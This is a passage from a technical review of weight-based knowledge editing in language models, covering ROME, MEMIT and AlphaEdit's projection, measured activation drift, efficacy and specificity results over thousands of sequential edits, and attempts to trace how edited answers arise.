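$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}.$$

Here $C = KK^\top$, where the columns of $K$ are keys from a sample of Wikipedia text, so $C$ measures how strongly each direction appears in the keys of ordinary text. The numerator of $\Lambda$ is the difference between the desired value and the current one. Multiplying the update by $k_*$ cancels the denominator, so the new output is exactly $v_*$.

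The update has rank one because it is the product of one column and one row. For any other key $k$, it changes the output by $\Lambda\,(k_*^\top C^{-1}k)$. The factor $C^{-1}$ makes this change small but not zero for keys in directions that are common in ordinary text.

The method therefore finds the hidden vector $v_*$ by gradient descent and calculates the weight change algebraically. Like DAS, the search for $v_*$ uses only the model's output, and neither loss term requires $v_*$ to resemble a value the MLP produces on ordinary text.

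MEMIT, a later method from Meng's team, inserts many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. With new keys $K_1$, their target values $V_1$ and a sample of stored keys $K_0$, the update to one matrix is

$$\Delta = (V_1 - WK_1)\,K_1^\top\,(K_0K_0^\top + K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}.$$

This is a least-squares compromise between producing the new values and keeping the old ones, so it generally achieves neither exactly.

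### Projecting the update away from stored keys

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, replace the compromise with a constraint. They estimate $K_0$ from 100,000 Wikipedia facts and find the directions that the stored keys don't use, which are the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^\top$ with eigenvalue zero. With these as the columns of $\hat U$, the matrix $P = \hat U \hat U^\top$ keeps only the part of a key that lies in the unused directions. A stored key has no such part, so $PK_0 = 0$ and

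$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0.$$

The stored keys give the same outputs as before, however large $\Delta$ is. The update can then be chosen to fit the new facts, with one penalty on its size and another on disturbing earlier edits.

A matrix with two inputs and one output shows how far the protection extends. Let $W = (2, 0)$, and suppose all the sampled keys are multiples of (1, 0). The edit must change the output for the key (1, 1) from 2 to 5. It can change only the second weight, so without the size penalty the update is (0, 3).

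| Key | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), in the sampled direction | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 1), edited | 2 | 5 |
| (0, 1), outside the sampled direction | 0 | 3 |
| (1, 0.1), slightly outside it | 2 | 2.3 |

The guarantee covers the sampled keys and their linear combinations. The sample did not include the key (0, 1), which might belong to a fact that the model recalled correctly before the edit.

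The last row matters because real eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero. A sample of 100,000 keys can span every direction of a much lower-dimensional space, in which case any nonzero update changes the output for at least one of them. Fang and colleagues therefore treat eigenvalues up to 0.01 as zero, so even sampled keys can have small components in the directions that the edit uses.

The projection also leaves the search for $v_*$ unchanged. It limits which inputs the edit affects, not which later units produce the new answer.

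### Activations before and after editing

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, measured how much a single edit changes the MLP outputs of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used 100,000 prompts from C4, a collection of web text, and computed the Euclidean distance between the output vectors before and after the edit. The table gives the average distances for AlphaEdit. The third column gives the typical size of the unedited outputs along their most variable direction, calculated from the singular values in the same paper.

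| Layer | Average distance moved | Typical size | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.24 | 0.61 | 2.0 |
| 15 | 2.64 | 1.60 | 1.7 |
| 25 | 3.27 | 1.96 | 1.7 |
| 30 | 9.00 | 15.57 | 0.6 |
| 31 | 0.05 | 41.12 | 0.001 |

The distance increases up to layer 30, but the activations grow faster, so the relative change falls. These figures need checking because MEMIT's averages at layers 5, 10 and 15 equal AlphaEdit's to two decimal places, although the methods compute different updates. The sudden drop at layer 31 is also hard to explain.

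Gupta, Fang and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest evidence on how drift accumulates. In *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing*, they used ROME to edit layer 17 of GPT-2 XL repeatedly. After 100, 500 and 2,000 edits, they ran a million tokens of Wikipedia through the model and measured the length of the residual-stream vectors. The lengths stayed the same up to layer 17 but shrank in later layers as the number of edits grew. After 2,000 edits, the vectors at layer 40 were about half their original length. Meanwhile, the norm of the edited weight matrix kept growing.

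Gupta and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to tell which of two layers an activation came from. On the unedited model, the classifiers were almost always right. On the edited model, they began to make errors just after layer 17, and after 2,000 edits they assigned many activations to the wrong layer. The team interprets this as the activations moving to a different region of the space. Some of the errors could come from the shorter vectors alone, because these classifiers respond to length as well as direction.

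Evidence conflicts on how much successive AlphaEdit edits shift hidden states. Fang and colleagues compared the hidden states for 1,000 factual prompts before and after 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, GPT-J and GPT-2 XL. They plotted the states with t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional points on a plane while trying to keep neighbours together. AlphaEdit's points stayed close to the original distribution on all three models, while those of rival methods moved clearly. The team also measured the shift on the plane, using the overlap of the distributions along each axis, the Hausdorff distance (the largest gap between a point in one set and its nearest neighbour in the other) and the share of edited points within the original range. Adding AlphaEdit's projection to rival methods reduced the shift on every measure.

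*On the Superimposed Noise Accumulation Problem in Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) repeats the t-SNE comparison on Llama 3 8B after 3,000 edits from CounterFact, a collection of false facts for testing edits. It reports significant shifts for AlphaEdit and little shift for its own method, DeltaEdit. The disagreement might come from the extra 1,000 edits or from the plots themselves, because t-SNE doesn't preserve distances between distant points and so its plots are a poor measure of how far hidden states have moved. *MetaKE* (2026) and *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) also use t-SNE plots to argue that their own methods cause less drift.

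*FisherEdit* (2026) measures distances in the original space instead. For each edit to Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, it compares the last token's hidden state before and after editing, both for the edited prompt and for ten prompts about related facts that should not change. Hidden states for the related prompts moved less with FisherEdit than with AlphaEdit. The difference was clear at layer 4, the first edited layer, and smaller at layer 8, the last. This comparison also comes from the developers of a competing method, but it measures the right quantity, the change in hidden states, on the inputs that an edit is most likely to disturb by mistake.

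### Effects on other answers

Behavioural tests measure whether the model still answers other questions correctly and don't require access to its activations. On CounterFact, efficacy is the percentage of edits for which the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. Specificity is the percentage of prompts about similar subjects for which it still gives the correct answer a higher probability than the new one. Choosing between the two answers at random would give about 50% on both.

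Fang and colleagues report that after 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit had an efficacy of 98.9%, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT and 64.4% for ROME. AlphaEdit also had the highest specificity, at 67.9%, but the unedited model had scored 89.5%. The projection therefore did not protect many facts about similar subjects, even though the hidden states for the 1,000 factual prompts seemed stable.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit*", confirmed these scores and continued to 10,000 edits. Each cell gives efficacy, then specificity.

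| Model | Unedited | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 7.8 / 89.5 | 99.3 / 69.0 | 49.0 / 49.5 | 69.4 / 52.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.2 / 87.1 | 97.5 / 66.5 | 48.2 / 46.7 | 47.5 / 44.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | 22.1 / 78.1 | 99.5 / 66.1 | 49.2 / 51.3 | 48.5 / 51.8 |
| GPT-J | 15.7 / 83.4 | 99.8 / 75.7 | 48.3 / 51.4 | 97.8 / 62.2 |

After 5,000 edits, all four models were close to chance. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the edits had used up the free directions, but they did not measure activations. They also can't say whether GPT-J's recovery is real or an artefact of the evaluation. AlphaEdit failed on Phi-3 and Gemma-2 after only 2,000 edits. In Gemma-2, a normalisation step rescales the MLP's output, which may break the assumption that a change in weights adds directly to the residual stream.

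Ren and colleagues used a stricter test in which the model writes a full answer and a second model judges it. After sequential edits with AlphaEdit, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the new answer 69.5% of the time but scored only 8.4% on unrelated questions. An unedited reasoning model scored only 15.5% on the same kind of test, so the test seems to count correct answers rather than unchanged ones, and part of the low score reflects questions that the models could not answer even without edits.

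Ren's team also tried to connect drift with behaviour. For each principal direction of the activations, they divided the change after an edit by the typical size of the unedited activations in that direction, so the same absolute change gives a larger ratio in directions where activations are typically small. The ratio would grow in proportion to the number of edits if every edit shifted the activations the same way, and roughly with the square root of that number if the shifts were in random directions.

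Larger ratios were associated with worse scores on unrelated questions for ROME (rank correlation −0.91) and MEMIT (−0.73), but not for AlphaEdit (0.03). The two strong correlations don't prove that drift caused the damage, since drift and damage both tend to increase as edits accumulate. Ren and colleagues don't assume that the weak directions carry meaning, so a large ratio in those directions may be harmless. Conversely, *Beyond Local Edits* (2026) reports drift in representations and behaviour that the usual test prompts miss.

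### The route to the new answer

Even if other hidden states stayed in place, that would not show how the edited model produces its new answer. Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026) come closest to tracing this in *The Anatomy of an Edit*. They split the log probability of an answer into contributions from each layer's attention and MLP, and compared these before and after editing. They studied GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B with fine-tuning, ROME, MEMIT and in-context editing, which puts the new fact in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged.

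With all four methods, attention in the middle and late layers did most to promote the new answer, while attention and MLPs together suppressed the old one. This fits the second half of the route Meng and colleagues proposed, in which attention copies the recalled fact to the end of the prompt. But in-context editing gives a similar pattern without changing any stored fact, so a layer-level pattern can't show that the new answer uses the same attention heads or MLP features as the old one. The analysis also only measures components' contributions, without removing any component to test whether the answer depends on it.

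Other evidence suggests that edits can bypass part of the original computation. Cao and colleagues cite *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) for the finding that where a fact seems to originate poorly predicts where an edit will work. If an edit works just as well elsewhere, its success doesn't confirm that it changed the fact where it was originally stored. *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* (2024) suggests that edits may add a signal to the existing circuit without altering what the model has stored. In one example, an attention head that had extracted the answer to a two-step question before the edit extracted the newly edited fact, "China", afterward. The edit acted through the original circuit but overrode the rest of the reasoning.

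An edit can also usefully change intermediate steps. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) tests MCircKE, a method that edits a circuit of components for two-step questions. The hidden states were converted into word rankings using the model's output layer. The new answer to the first step rose from a median rank of 1,072 to 34 at the final layer. The new fact is therefore present while the model works on the question, but its rank doesn't show which components put it there.

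Nobody seems to have run the direct test for weight edits, which would be similar to the one behind ρ. This would mean finding the heads and MLP features that supported the old answer, switching them off in the edited model and measuring how much of the new answer's probability remains. The edited MLP would need separate treatment, because removing it would also remove the edit.
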